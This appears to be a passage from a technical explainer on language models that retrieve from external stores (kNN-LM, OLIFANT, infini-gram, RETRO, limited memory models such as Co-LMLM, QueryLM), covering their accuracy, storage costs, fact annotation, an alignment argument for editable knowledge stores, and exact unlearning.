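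Chiang and colleagues then tested how irrelevant detail in training text affects a network's predictions. They invented a village of 500 people and trained GPT-2 XL, the largest version of a model that OpenAI released in 2019, on sentences of the form "[villager], who [description], is the parent of [child]". The test sentences left out the description. The description has nothing to do with who the child is, so a perfect model would predict equally well without it, giving each child a probability of 1/2 when the parent has two. The trained network fell far short of this. Adding a store made from the same sentences helped somewhat, lowering perplexity from 19.66 to 17.69. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much larger model, also failed a version of the test when used without a store. A store can therefore reduce this weakness of ordinary training, but the researchers say that how it does so remains unclear.

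### OLIFANT

OLIFANT uses no neural network at all. As van den Bosch, Risco Patón and colleagues explain in *Memory-based Language Models* (2025), it applies the Tilburg learner, TiMBL, to the task of predicting the next token. Each stored example consists of four tokens of context and the token that followed. Without an encoder, "similar" has a very literal meaning. The program compares two contexts position by position and adds up a penalty for each position where the tokens differ:

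$$\Delta(X,Y)=\sum_{i=1}^{4} w_i\,\delta(x_i,y_i)$$

Here δ is 0 if the two tokens are the same and 1 if they are not, so OLIFANT treats synonyms such as "wrote" and "authored" as being as different as two unrelated words. The weight $w_i$ measures how much information position i gives about the next token, and it is always largest for the position just before that token.

Comparing a new context with every example would take too long, so OLIFANT arranges the examples in a tree. The first level branches on the last token of the context, the next level on the token before that, and so on. It can use the tree in three ways. The full method finds the true nearest neighbours. A hybrid follows matching branches as far as it can, then searches for neighbours only among the examples below that point. A pruned version also follows matching branches, but it drops every branch that would not change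 the most likely prediction, which makes the tree 90–95% smaller. After training on 100 million tokens, the full method made just over one prediction per second, the hybrid 118 and the pruned version 739. All three were about equally accurate.

One test context was "membrane was synthesized", which OLIFANT splits into four tokens. The stored examples matched at most the last two tokens, which together form "synthesized". Twenty examples matched both, and most continued with "by", so OLIFANT predicted "by". The actual next word was "through", which did not follow "synthesized" in any of the twenty.

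The researchers compared OLIFANT with GPT-2 and with GPT-Neo, a similar family of models from the research group EleutherAI. OLIFANT had up to about 5 billion tokens of educational web text, while GPT-2 had trained on an estimated 9 billion tokens and GPT-Neo on nearly 200 billion. Above 1 billion tokens, OLIFANT's accuracy rose at a rate of 7.3 percentage points per tenfold increase in text, and the fitted line gives about 31% at 5 billion tokens. The researchers say their best results only approach those of GPT-2, which was six years old by then. They estimate that OLIFANT would reach between 39% and 48% with a trillion tokens, depending on whether the steeper trend above 1 billion tokens continues. This is a long extrapolation from five measurements, and accuracy may level off because OLIFANT uses only four tokens of context, compared with up to 1,024 for the GPT models.

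The same paper reports lower perplexities for two versions of OLIFANT than for the GPT models, but these figures are not comparable. OLIFANT gives a probability of zero to any token that it does not find among the neighbours, and a single zero makes perplexity infinite, so the researchers left those tokens out. The hybrid gave a probability above zero to only 41.9% of the actual next tokens after training on 100 million tokens, and to 63% after training on 5.5 billion. GPT-2 gave every token some probability, so its score includes the hard cases that OLIFANT's leaves out.

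OLIFANT's clearest advantage is its low energy use. The researchers estimate that, on ordinary processors, the hybrid caused 0.13 mg of CO₂ emissions per predicted token, against 3.2 mg for GPT-2 XL. Running GPT-2 XL on a graphics chip would narrow the gap, since doing so with the smallest GPT-2 cut its electricity use to about a third.

### Infini-gram

Infini-gram also works without a network, but it can use a context of any length. It is one of the n-gram models, which predict a word from how often it followed the previous few words in a collection of text. A 5-gram model uses only the previous four words. Infini-gram instead finds the longest ending of the context that occurs in its collection and counts which words came next. Suppose the context ends in "was educated at Trinity", and the longest ending found in the collection is "educated at Trinity". If that phrase occurs ten times,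 nine before "College" and one before "Hall", infini-gram gives "College" a probability of 0.9.

Counting phrases of every length in advance would produce an impossibly large table. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a suffix array, a list of every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by all the text from that position onward. All the places where "educated at Trinity" begins are therefore next to each other in the list. The program finds the first and the last, and gets the count from their places in the list. Finding a place in a list of a trillion positions takes about 40 steps, because each step halves the part left to search. The index needs seven bytes per token, two for the token and five for its entry in the sorted list, and it can stay entirely on disk. The researchers indexed 5 trillion tokens this way.

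The test of infini-gram's accuracy used 360 billion tokens of the Pile, a public collection of text, after removing documents that overlapped too much with the test texts. Infini-gram gave the right next token a probability above one half in 47% of cases, compared with 29% for a 5-gram model with the same data. The figure was above 75% when infini-gram could match at least 15 tokens of context. It was also about 75% when the matching phrase had only one continuation in the collection, which was true for more than half of all tokens. Infini-gram was good at finishing long words, set phrases and names, but poor at recalling facts, such as the first token of a name.

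Liu and colleagues also mixed infini-gram's predictions with those of neural networks, using the same formula as a kNN-LM but with a separate λ for phrases that had only one known continuation. With 1.8 trillion tokens of text, infini-gram lowered the perplexity of the 70-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama-2 from 4.65 to 3.95. It lowered the 13-billion version's perplexity from 5.43 to 4.42, below that of the larger version on its own. Some of this improvement may come from text that Llama-2 had not trained on. But infini-gram also lowered the perplexity of GPT-Neo's largest version from 7.77 to 6.76 using only the Pile, which GPT-Neo had trained on.

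Khandelwal and colleagues had earlier added n-gram predictions to their network and gained only 0.2 points. Their n-gram models drew on 103 million words. With thousands of times more text, exact matches are far more common, so a system can work without an encoder to identify similar phrases.

### Lower perplexity without better writing

Perplexity can drop without most predictions improving. With λ = 0.25, a word that the neighbours fail to suggest loses a quarter of its probability, which is the most any word can lose. The possible gains are much larger. If the network gives the right word a probability of 0.01 and the store gives it 0.91, the mixture gives it 0.235, more than 23 times the network's figure. Perplexity depends on the product of all the probabilities, so this one gain outweighs the loss of a quarter on each of ten other words.

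*kNN-LM Does Not Improve Open-ended Text Generation* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2023) found this pattern in practice. On WikiText-103, the store made predictions slightly worse for most tokens but so much better for a few that the perplexity of a small GPT-2 model fell from 14.8 to 12.6. But when a model writes text word by word, a much better prediction for one word does not repair slightly worse choices at the others.

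Researchers gave a network alone and a kNN-LM, which adds a store of text, the openings of 5,000 Wikipedia passages, and each model wrote 256 more tokens per passage. Automatic measures of quality showed no clear winner. The texts written with the store were statistically a little closer to human writing, but GPT-3, a larger model, assigned them lower probability. They also shared fewer names with the real continuations, although many people had expected a store to reduce made-up facts. Three English teachers and editors compared pairs of texts without knowing which model wrote which. They preferred the network alone 51% of the time and the kNN-LM 49%.

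Part of the problem is that the search works less well on a model's own writing. The stored contexts all come from human text. As the generated passage gets longer, it becomes less like any of them, and its nearest neighbours lead to a wider range of next words. Liu and colleagues noticed a related problem in early trials, where infini-gram sometimes picked a completely irrelevant token and the network then continued from the mistake.

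Wang and colleagues studied networks with at most 247 million weights, so we can't tell from their study how a store would affect the writing of a much larger model. Some uses of a kNN-LM also don't involve writing text. For example, *kNNProxy* (2026) uses a store to bring one model's probabilities closer to those of a stronger model, as a step in detecting machine-written text.

### Questions that need reasoning

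Language models with lower perplexity usually do better on other tasks too. Geng, Zhao and Rush (2025), in *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning*, tested whether this holds when the improvement comes from a store of text. They paired three models of seven or eight billion weights (Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral) with each of two stores. One contained Wikipedia text, news and reviews, and the other about 4,000 mathematics textbooks. Each store lowered perplexity on its own kind of text and raised it on the other. For Llama-2, the textbooks lowered perplexity on mathematics from 7.90 to 7.23, while the store of general text raised it to 8.75.

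The stores often helped a little with tasks that depend on recognising familiar patterns, such as deciding whether a review is positive. Llama-2's accuracy on one set of customer reviews rose from 74.6% to 77.0%. On tasks that need reasoning or several pieces of knowledge, the stores mostly made no difference or made results worse.

| Task, with the general store | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
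| Harder school science questions | 41.8 → 38.3 | 44.9 → 43.9 | 46.4 → 46.2 |
| Questions that combine facts from Wikipedia (HotpotQA) | 22.7 → 22.5 | 25.1 → 24.5 | 21.0 → 20.8 |
| School mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 14.8 → 12.1 | 45.7 → 44.3 | 36.3 → 36.5 |

A few scores improved, such as Llama-2's on a test of common sense, which rose from 69.4% to 70.3%. Even the mathematics textbooks did not help much with mathematics problems, though they hurt performance less than the general store did.

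One example in the paper shows how the search goes wrong. The question asks which two rivers meet in the town where Copsi, earl of Northumbria, went to live. Answering it requires knowing that Copsi lived in York and that the Ouse meets the Foss there. The question's text ends with "The two rivers are", and the search looks for contexts similar to that phrase. It found a passage about York, but also one about a publisher named Two Rivers Press, which raised the probability of the useless word "founded".

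Geng and colleagues tested whether better searching would solve the problem by putting the test questions and their answers into the store, so that the right answer was always among the neighbours. Accuracy on a set of multiple-choice science questions rose from 55.8% to 95.6%. But on two sets where the model had to write the answer itself, scores rose only from 23.6% to 46.4% and from 25.1% to 49.9%.

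One possible reason is the mixing formula. The researchers set λ to at most 0.3, so the network's prediction always had at least 70% of the weight. If the network gives a wrong word a probability of 0.5, that word keeps at least 0.35 in the mixture, while the store adds at most 0.3 to the right word, even if every neighbour predicts it. A larger λ would give the store more weight, but that would include neighbours like Two Rivers Press. More fundamentally, the network in a kNN-LM never receives the retrieved passages as input. Each neighbour contributes only a single next word, so the network can't combine one passage about Copsi with another about York. Retrieval-augmented generation avoids this limit by putting the passages into the model's input.

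### Rare words

Khandelwal and colleagues looked through cases where the store did much better than the network and found that many involved rare patterns, such as names, facts and near-copies of earlier sentences. They concluded that a store is especially useful for patterns that appear too rarely for a network to learn. This is plausible because one stored example is enough for a lookup. However, they selected cases where the store did well, so their analysis cannot show how it does on rare words in general.

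Nishida, Morishita and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Tail Crisis in Nearest Neighbor Language Models*, measured how a store affects GPT-2 XL's predictions of rare words. They divided WikiText-103 in a new way so that the test articles contained more rare words. The store still lowered overall perplexity from 17.30 to 15.68, but the improvement came from common words. Tokens with fewer than about 100,000 occurrences in the store got a lower probability from the neighbours than from the network, and the difference was largest for those with fewer than about 1,000. For example, the store made "FreeBSD" and "intoxicated" less likely when they were correct.

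Rare words benefit little from retrieval, mainly because the search usually fails to find them. A rare word has few entries in the store, and these are scattered among the embeddings of other words, so many entries for other words may lie closer to the query. Compression makes this worse by distorting the keys of rare words more than those of common ones. Rare contexts did not benefit much either. The network and the retrieved neighbours gave similar probabilities to the right word however rare the three preceding tokens were.

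OLIFANT chooses rare tokens more often than GPT-2 does, which van den Bosch and colleagues take as support for the original idea. But the comparison doesn't show how often those choices are right.

In *Does Episodic Memory Help Close the Lexical Frequency Gap*, Liu and Kim (2026) report that a store can help models with the grammar of sentences that contain rare words. They gave models pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and checked whether the models gave the grammatical one a higher probability. For sentences with relative clauses, GPT-2 XL was right in 89% of pairs with common words but only 41% of pairs with rare words. Adding a store raised these figures to 95% and 70%, which narrowed the gap from 48 points to 25. In tests of subject-verb agreement, accuracy rose from 71% to 83% for rare words and stayed about the same for common ones. Part of the benefit may come from the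 search settings, since the researchers chose ones that worked well for rare words.

The two findings are compatible. Both sentences in a grammar test contain the same rare words and often differ in a small, common word such as "is" or "are", so the model doesn't have to produce a rare word. Liu and Kim also found that a neighbour was useful mainly if it had the same grammatical structure as the test sentence. Randomly chosen examples with that structure helped more than the most similar examples without it.

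### Storage and speed

A kNN-LM needs far more space than the text it stores, because it keeps a long list of numbers for each token. *Efficient Nearest Neighbor Language Models* (2021) gives 200 GB for a store of 100 million tokens, with 1,024 two-byte numbers per token. *MLP Memory* (2025), which trains a network to imitate the store, gives nearly 500 GB for WikiText-103, even with the smallest GPT-2. The text-only systems need much less space.

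| System | Text stored | Size | Bytes per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| kNN-LM, uncompressed | 100 million tokens | 200 GB | about 2,000 |
| OLIFANT, hybrid version | 1 billion tokens | 57 GB | 57 |
| infini-gram | 1.4 trillion tokens | 10 TB | 7 |

At the kNN-LM's storage rate per token, infini-gram's 5 trillion tokens would take up about 10,000 TB. Compression can save much of this space, as the 64-byte keys of Khandelwal and colleagues show. Shorter embeddings also save space and don't necessarily reduce accuracy. In an experiment Xu and colleagues mention, cutting the keys from 1,024 numbers to 512 slightly improved perplexity, from 16.46 to 16.25. OLIFANT's tree has to fit into working memory, and its largest models need about 256 GB, while infini-gram can leave its index on disk.

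A kNN-LM is also slower than its network alone, because it normally searches the store once for every token. Khandelwal and colleagues needed about 25 minutes for 250,000 tokens, or roughly 170 tokens per second. *Neuro-Symbolic Language Modeling with Automaton-augmented Retrieval* (2022) presents a way to skip the search for most tokens. Infini-gram takes up to 0.2 seconds to compute the probabilities of all possible next tokens, which is slow for generating text, though fast for a search through more than a trillion tokens.

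These requirements limit what researchers have been able to test. Larger models tend to have longer embeddings, so their stores take up more space. Geng and colleagues used models with 4,096 numbers per embedding. At two bytes per number, their largest store, with 610 million tokens, would need about 5 TB uncompressed. They say they stopped there because of computing costs and that larger stores or models might give different results, though they think more general web text is unlikely to improve reasoning. Infini-gram has been tested with a thousand times more text and a model of 70 billion weights, but those tests measured perplexity, not reasoning.

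## Training language models to look facts up instead of memorising them

A kNN-LM does not pass the text it finds to its network. In *Rethinking Data Use in Large Language Models*, Min, Hajishirzi and Zettlemoyer (2025) call the alternative retrieval augmentation, where the network receives this text as part of its input. Limited memory language models (LMLMs) go further by learning to look facts up during training, and that training does little to reward memorising the facts they can look up.

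### REALM, RAG and RETRO

REALM, which Google researchers introduced in 2020, trains the search and the language model together. The language model predicts hidden words in a sentence, using both the rest of the sentence and a retrieved passage. When a passage makes the hidden words easier to predict, training adjusts the search to return such passages more often.

In the same year, a team led from Facebook published the original RAG system, which applied the idea to a network that writes whole answers. The system joins the retrieved passages to the question, and the network reads them as one long input. The name RAG now covers many similar systems.

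RETRO, which DeepMind published in 2022, brings in the retrieved text later. It splits the input into chunks, finds similar chunks in the store and encodes them separately. Extra layers in the network, called cross-attention layers, then use these encoded chunks while processing the input. With a store of two trillion tokens, RETRO predicted text about as well as OpenAI's GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, despite having only about 1/25 as many.

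A larger store doesn't always help this much. Min and colleagues found that models that read retrieved text improve less than hoped as the store grows, and that it is hard to increase how much text they read at once.

### Why these models still memorise facts

Training reduces a network's loss, which is high when the network gives the right tokens a low probability. Suppose the training text contains "Napoleon was born on August 15, 1769". If nothing in the input gives the date, the network can reduce its loss on the date's tokens only by storing the date in its weights.

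A typical RAG system adds search to an already trained network. REALM and RETRO retrieve text during training, which can reduce memorisation, but they are still trained to predict factual words even when the retrieved text doesn't contain them. All these models therefore have two sources for many facts, their weights and the text store. If someone corrects the store, the old fact may remain in the weights, and if the search finds nothing useful, the model can still answer from memory.

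Memorising facts also uses up a network's capacity. *KARLA* (2026), which describes another method of connecting a language model to a knowledge base, cites an estimate of about two bits of factual knowledge per weight. At that rate, a network with 360 million weights could hold 720 million bits, or three bits for each of 240 million facts. Three bits are enough to pick one of eight possible answers, but picking one day out of two centuries takes about 16 bits.

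### The first limited memory language model

Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, proposed changing both the training text and the loss so that models are not pushed to memorise facts. They later replaced "large" with "limited" in the name. Their store holds facts as triples of subject, relation and object, such as "Napoleon – Birth Date – August 15, 1769".

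To build the store, the researchers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, mark facts in a small set of documents. They then filtered out the tenth of GPT-4o's lookups that were hardest to predict, because GPT-4o could read ahead in the passage and some of its lookups depended on words that a model writing from left to right would not have yet. A smaller model learned from the remaining examples and marked the facts in about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia. This process produced 54.6 million entries about 9.5 million subjects.

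The program also inserts each lookup into the training text, just before the fact. The sentence about Napoleon then consists of these pieces:

| Piece of training text | Counts towards the loss |
|---|---|
| "Napoleon was born on" | yes |
| a marker that opens the lookup, then the query "Napoleon, Birth Date" and a marker that requests the answer | yes |
| "August 15, 1769", as returned by the store, and a closing marker | no |
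| "August 15, 1769", from the original sentence | yes |

The loss for a text of T tokens is

$$L(\theta)=-\sum_{t=1}^{T} m_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}).$$

Here θ is the network's weights, $x_t$ is the token at position t, $x_{<t}$ is everything before it, and $p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ is the probability that the network gives to the right token. The switch $m_t$ is 0 for the returned fact and the closing marker, and 1 for everything else. Without it, the network would have to predict the date before it had appeared in the text. Because the switch excludes the first occurrence of the date, the network only has to predict the second, which it can copy from the first. It still has to learn when to open a lookup and what query to write.

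When the finished model produces the opening marker, it then writes a query. A program turns the query into an embedding and finds the most similar entry, so the wording doesn't have to match exactly. If the cosine similarity is below 0.6, the program returns the word "unknown". Zhao and colleagues did not train the model to handle this reply.

The researchers compared LMLMs with ordinary models of the same design and training text. On new Wikipedia text, lookups lowered the perplexity of a model with 382 million weights from 7.7 to 6.3. It would have fallen to 5.2 if the model had received the correct fact every time, so bad queries and failed searches prevented a good part of the possible gain. Even the 6.3 figure is somewhat generous, because the researchers chose where the lookups went and left the model to write only the queries.

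The final version of *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* also compares the LMLM with much larger models on three tests of factual accuracy. FactScore measures the share of statements in a generated biography that a reference source supports. In T-REx, a model completes factual sentences, and the PopQA questions used here are about obscure subjects.

| Model | FactScore | T-REx | PopQA |
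|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, 382 million weights | 14.0% | 52.0% | 22.7% |
| LMLM, 382 million weights | 31.9% | 58.1% | 50.8% |
| Llama-2, 7 billion weights | 34.0% | 60.5% | 29.2% |

The LMLM scored close to a model with 18 times as many weights on two tests and far higher than it on obscure subjects, which rarely appear often enough in training data for a network to memorise them. Zhao and colleagues helped the LMLM time its searches by forcing a lookup at the missing word in T-REx and by raising the probability of the lookup markers when it wrote biographies.

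The researchers also tried moving only some of the facts to the store, starting with those that were hardest for an ordinary network to learn. Perplexity and FactScore kept improving as they moved more facts, until the store held every marked fact. General language ability stayed about the same.

### Co-LMLM: searching without a written query

Many facts don't fit into a subject, a relation and an object, and a written query leaves out most of the context. In Co-LMLM, which Feldman and colleagues at Cornell University presented in July 2026, an entry can be any short piece of text, such as "transfers email to the email client's computer", and the model searches without writing a query.

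When Co-LMLM needs a fact, it produces a single opening marker. The program then takes the network's last-layer embedding of the text so far and uses it as the query. It finds the closest key in the store, copies the attached text into the model's input and adds a closing marker, after which the model continues writing. For example, when asked who wrote the novel *Smoke*, the model opened a lookup, received "Lisa Unger", and used the name in its own sentence. If no key has a similarity of at least 0.7, the model continues writing without a fact.

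Like a kNN-LM, Co-LMLM searches with the network's own embedding. But it searches only where it has produced a marker, not at every token, and it takes the retrieved phrase as input.

Co-LMLM learns to write and to search at the same time. The loss for writing is

$$L_{NTP}=-\sum_{t\notin M}\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

where NTP stands for next-token prediction. M is the set of positions after an opening marker, up to and including the closing marker. Leaving them out has the same effect as setting $m_t$ to 0 in the first LMLM. The opening marker itself counts, because the model has to learn when to search.

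To train the search, Feldman and colleagues pair each fact with a question that it answers. For fact i in a group of B facts, $f_i$ is the network's embedding at the opening marker in the document, and $q_i$ is its embedding at the end of the matching question. The program scales all of these embeddings to length 1, so the product of $f_i$ and $q_k$, written $s_{ik}$ here, is the cosine similarity between place i and question k. The loss for searching is

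$$L_{CL}=-\frac{1}{2B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{k} e^{s_{ik}/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{k} e^{s_{ki}/\tau}}\right],$$

where k runs over all B facts in the group.

This is a contrastive loss, which pulls matching pairs together and pushes the others apart. The first fraction measures how well a place in the document matches its own question compared with all B questions, and the second measures how well the question matches its own place compared with the other places. The temperature τ, set to 0.07, works as it does in softmax voting.

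Suppose a group has three questions. If the right question has a similarity of 0.8 and the others have 0.6 and 0.5, the first fraction is 0.93 and adds 0.07 to the loss before averaging. If the right question instead has a similarity of 0.6 and a wrong one has 0.8, the fraction drops to 0.05 and adds 2.9, so training makes a much larger correction.

The total loss is $L_{NTP}+\lambda L_{CL}$, with λ = 0.25. This λ sets how much the search counts in training and is unrelated to the mixing weight of a kNN-LM. After training, the program runs the network over all the documents once more and stores the embedding at each opening marker as a key, with the marked text as its value. The questions are needed only during training, to give similar embeddings to places in different documents that call for the same fact, even when the wording around them differs.

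### How well Co-LMLM predicts text and answers questions

Feldman and colleagues trained models with 135 million and 360 million weights on Wikipedia, and another 360-million-weight model mainly on 90 billion tokens of educational web pages. They measured perplexity on articles from Simple English Wikipedia. The store, built from the ordinary English Wikipedia, probably contains most of the same facts in different wording. The test can therefore focus on the quality of the lookups, but it gives less evidence about subjects that the store does not cover.

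The lookups lowered perplexity from 14.4 to 11.8 for the smaller model and from 14.0 to 10.5 for the larger one. The model trained on web pages also had a lower perplexity than SmolLM2, a published model of the same size trained on about 40 times more data. SmolLM2 trained on a broader mix of text, so it may predict encyclopedia text less well. The comparison also leaves out the probability of Co-LMLM opening its lookups in the right places. Counting every lookup marker against Co-LMLM raised its perplexity but did not change the order of the models.

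On a collection of web pages, Co-LMLM did poorly when its store held only 240 million entries from Wikipedia. Adding the facts from the web pages it had trained on brought the store to 2.2 billion entries, and the model's perplexity fell well below SmolLM2's. The extra entries barely affected the results on Simple English Wikipedia, so the search still worked in a store nine times larger.

Co-LMLM's largest gains were on questions with short factual answers. The table gives the results for the 360-million-weight models trained on web pages, with the Wikipedia store.

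| Test | Ordinary model | Co-LMLM | Co-LMLM without its store |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, general trivia | 18.6% | 36.9% | 9.2% |
| PopQA, obscure subjects | 18.9% | 50.6% | 17.3% |
| SimpleQA Verified, difficult facts | 1.3% | 21.7% | 0.5% |
| T-REx | 50.5% | 54.5% | 33.3% |
| FactScore | 11.9% | 33.3% | 16.2% |

The score of 21.7% on SimpleQA Verified is close to that of gpt-4o-mini, a far larger OpenAI model, and above that of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. However, the test is meant to measure what models have stored in their weights, and the small network could look facts up while the other two models could not. The result shows that a small network can use a large store well, but not that it matches those models in other respects. On TriviaQA, where many answers are better known, the largest version of SmolLM2 scored 45.1% without looking anything up.

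Ordinary retrieval augmentation is a fairer comparison. When given four Wikipedia passages with each question, the ordinary 360-million-weight model scored 42.5% on TriviaQA and 86.4% on T-REx, beating Co-LMLM on both. It still scored lower than Co-LMLM on PopQA, with 33.9%, and SimpleQA Verified, with 15.3%. Many T-REx sentences come straight from Wikipedia, so a passage search can often find the exact sentence. When Co-LMLM received the same passages in addition to its own lookups, its scores rose to 48.8% on TriviaQA and 27.8% on SimpleQA Verified.

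Co-LMLM also beat a rebuilt version of the first LMLM on most tests when both were trained on Wikipedia, for example scoring 21.2% against 5.6% on SimpleQA Verified. But the rebuilt model scored only 26.6% on PopQA, compared with the 50.8% reported for the original. The two teams used different networks and search settings, so scores are hard to compare between the papers.

### What remains in the weights

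Without its store, Co-LMLM did worse than the ordinary model on four of the five tests. This is good evidence that the training moved many facts out of the weights, since a model that had memorised them could have answered without the store. Co-LMLM still scored 33.3% on T-REx, so the training did not move all of them, though some of its correct answers were probably guesses from context. A sentence that begins "Jaideep Sahni (born 1968) is an Indian" has a limited number of likely endings, including the expected answer, "actor".

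Zhao and colleagues tested memorisation more directly by training models on facts about invented people. An ordinary model's loss on the answers fell quickly as it memorised them. The LMLM's loss on the returned facts stayed high throughout, as expected if the network cannot produce them without the store.

Both teams also tested deletion with TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. Feldman and colleagues added the authors' biographies to the store and trained Co-LMLM further on the questions, then deleted the entries for 5% of the material. In a statistical test, the result did not differ significantly from a model that had never received that material, and answers to other questions did not get worse. A competing method that removes facts by further training damaged knowledge the model was supposed to keep. But finding no significant difference is a weaker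 standard than exact unlearning, and the deletion left the model's weights unchanged.

### When lookups fail, and what they cost

Feldman and colleagues checked 100 of Co-LMLM's answers on PopQA and found 45 mistakes. In 32 cases the search returned the wrong fact, and in 12 the model never searched for the right one. In only one case did the model receive the right answer and fail to use it. Some of the wrong results came from ambiguous questions, such as who wrote *Rage*, the title of at least five books. Others came from a misleading word, as when a question about the director of a film called *The Photo* returned a cinematographer and a photography magazine.

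Forcing the model to search before every answer raised its score on SimpleQA Verified from 21.7% to 27.6%, so the model often fails to search when it should. On PopQA, the forced search corrected 101 answers but made 63 right answers wrong.

The researchers also trained a variant that writes out a question before each search. It scored only 7.5% on SimpleQA Verified. Excluding the search itself, it took 28.6 milliseconds to form each query, compared with 2.2 milliseconds for Co-LMLM. The returned text also takes up some of the model's input.

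A limited memory model's store needs far more space than its network. With 2.2 billion entries and keys compressed to 96 bytes, the keys alone take up about 210 GB, while the network's 360 million weights take up about 0.7 GB at two bytes each. Someone must also annotate the training text and build the index. If further training changes the network's embeddings, the old keys may no longer match them, and Feldman and colleagues leave open how to adapt an index in that case.

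### Who decides what counts as a fact

The annotation determines which knowledge goes into the store and which stays in the weights. For Co-LMLM, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro marked facts in 60,000 documents, and two smaller models learned to do the same for the rest. Gemini's instructions define a fact as text that someone might plausibly type a search engine query to find. The date of the Battle of Gettysburg qualifies, but "Paris is the capital of France" is excluded as common knowledge.

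Under this rule, the network learns that Paris is the capital of France in the ordinary way, so editing the store cannot change or remove that knowledge. The same applies to dictionary definitions, things a reader could infer, and any fact that the annotation misses. Which facts go into the store depends on the instructions and the annotating model. From the same Wikipedia text, the rebuilt version of the first LMLM extracted about 145 million entries and Co-LMLM about 240 million.

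The smaller annotators also make mistakes. Claude Opus 5 checked 790 annotations and judged 76% correct in every part. The annotators missed only 19 of 723 facts, but they often marked text that was not a fact, or marked too much or too little text. In a few cases, the question revealed its own answer or a fact from later in the document, which can still put that fact into the weights.

*Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) uses a program to replace the names of people, places and events with placeholders before training, so the network cannot connect any fact with a name. When someone asks a question, the program hides the names in the question and in any supporting text, then restores them in the answer. Hiding names is simpler than deciding which facts matter, but it makes the model depend on the text it receives for anything about a named subject.

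Even the broader annotation of Co-LMLM covers only facts that fit in a short phrase. Such a store has no obvious place for knowledge of how to carry out a proof or judge a legal argument. *Memory for Large Language Models* (Zhoubian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists learned lookup tables such as Engram among systems that separate memory from the main computation. These tables don't require anyone to define what counts as a fact, but people can't read their rows.

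### Larger models

The largest Co-LMLM has 360 million weights, and its developers did not test what happens to its lookups after the further training that turns a language model into an assistant. Ponkshe, Je and colleagues (2026) provide the nearest evidence in *Search From the Start*. They trained models with up to 3.3 billion weights on a similar principle. Their model, QueryLM, writes a web search query and reads the results, which do not count towards the training loss. Unlike an LMLM, it doesn't need a store of marked facts. With the same sources to search, a 400-million-weight QueryLM matched Co-LMLM on eight sets of questions, and it did better when it could search the open web.

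Learning to search from the start helped at every size. A QueryLM with 1.4 billion weights did at least as well on factual questions as an ordinary model with 3.3 billion, even though the ordinary model also received search results. But the advantage may shrink as models grow. When both types of model had practised searching and were given the same well-written queries, QueryLM did better at 400 million and 1.4 billion weights, and the ordinary model did better at 3.3 billion. Ponkshe and colleagues suggest that larger models know more facts and are better at using what they read, however they learned to search.

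The researchers also trained a version of QueryLM whose search results always contained the right answer, much as an LMLM's training text does. Without any retrieved text, this version had a perplexity of 10.17, compared with 7.57 for an ordinary model, so it had apparently memorised less. Its perplexity was 5.03 with the search results that came with the test documents, but 10.07 with its own live searches. A version trained on ordinary, less reliable search results had a perplexity of 7.78 with live searches and answered questions better. A model that always receives the right fact in training may therefore learn to depend on better search results than it will get in use.

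QueryLM also followed retrieved text more readily than an ordinary model when that text was wrong, so the tendency that makes a model easier to correct also makes it easier to mislead. For example, when a passage gave Albert Einstein's year of birth as 1889 instead of 1879, QueryLM shifted further towards the wrong year than the ordinary model did.

Training also takes more computation. In the Wikipedia experiments, queries and search results made up slightly more than half of the text the network processed. Keeping only the two most useful searches per document cut the computation by almost half but lowered the score on single-fact questions from 12.2% to 5.6%. Nobody has yet trained an LMLM or a QueryLM at the size of the leading commercial models, so it is unknown whether the benefits last at that scale.

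### External stores and AI alignment

External stores also appear in an argument about AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. Adjusting a trillion weights seems an inefficient way to record the 824th digit of pi, so future systems will probably keep detailed knowledge in a store and use their weights for skills and common sense. If so, people could inspect the knowledge a system relies on and correct it by editing the store, without having to change each system's experiences or rewards. The store might include a model of human laws, values and disagreements, built from history, fiction, court records and philosophy, which a system could consult before it acts.

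The stores in this argument would be networks of embeddings, connected roughly as grammar connects words, rather than lists of text snippets. Embeddings can express things that are hard to put into words. One assumption is that training would make the parts of such a network correspond to separate, recognisable ideas. An acknowledged difficulty is that people might be able to tell what an entry is about without understanding what it asserts. Co-LMLM avoids this difficulty by keeping the content of each entry as plain text and using embeddings only as keys, but it stores names, dates and short descriptions, which are much easier to separate than values.

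The argument also assumes that a system's behaviour depends on its store. The tests without a store support this for many facts in small models, but they don't show that a system would consult its store about values or follow what it found there. People also disagree about what entries about values should contain. The proposal also lets a network absorb the parts of the store it uses often, and editing the store would then leave the copy in the weights unchanged.

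## Deleting training data from the store

Deleting an entry from a store is quick, but it removes the example completely only if no other part of the system depends on it. Usually several parts do, and some are easy to overlook.

### What exact unlearning requires

Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, give a formal definition of exact unlearning, which requires the model to be the same as one that never had the example. Training a neural network involves random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples, so two training runs on the same data produce different models. The definition therefore compares probabilities. Let A(D) be the model that a training procedure A produces from the data D, and let U be a procedure that deletes the example x. The deletion is exact if, for every possible model m,

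$$\Pr[\,U(A(D),D,x)=m\,]=\Pr[\,A(D\setminus\{x\})=m\,].$$

Nobody can confirm that a model meets this standard by looking at one set of weights, because different training data can produce the same weights and the same data can produce different ones. The evidence has to come from the procedure. The standard is also stricter than differential privacy, a family of training methods that limit how much any one example can change the model but must allow some change, since otherwise the model would learn nothing.

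A model with a store consists of the store's entries, $S(D)$, and everything else that its builders computed from the training data $D$, $\theta(D)$, which includes the encoder's weights. Deleting the entry for $x$ leaves the pair $(S(D\setminus\{x\}),\theta(D))$, while building the model without $x$ gives $(S(D\setminus\{x\}),\theta(D\setminus\{x\}))$. The two match only if $\theta$ does not depend on $x$. The fruit list has no $\theta$, so deleting a fruit from it is exact.

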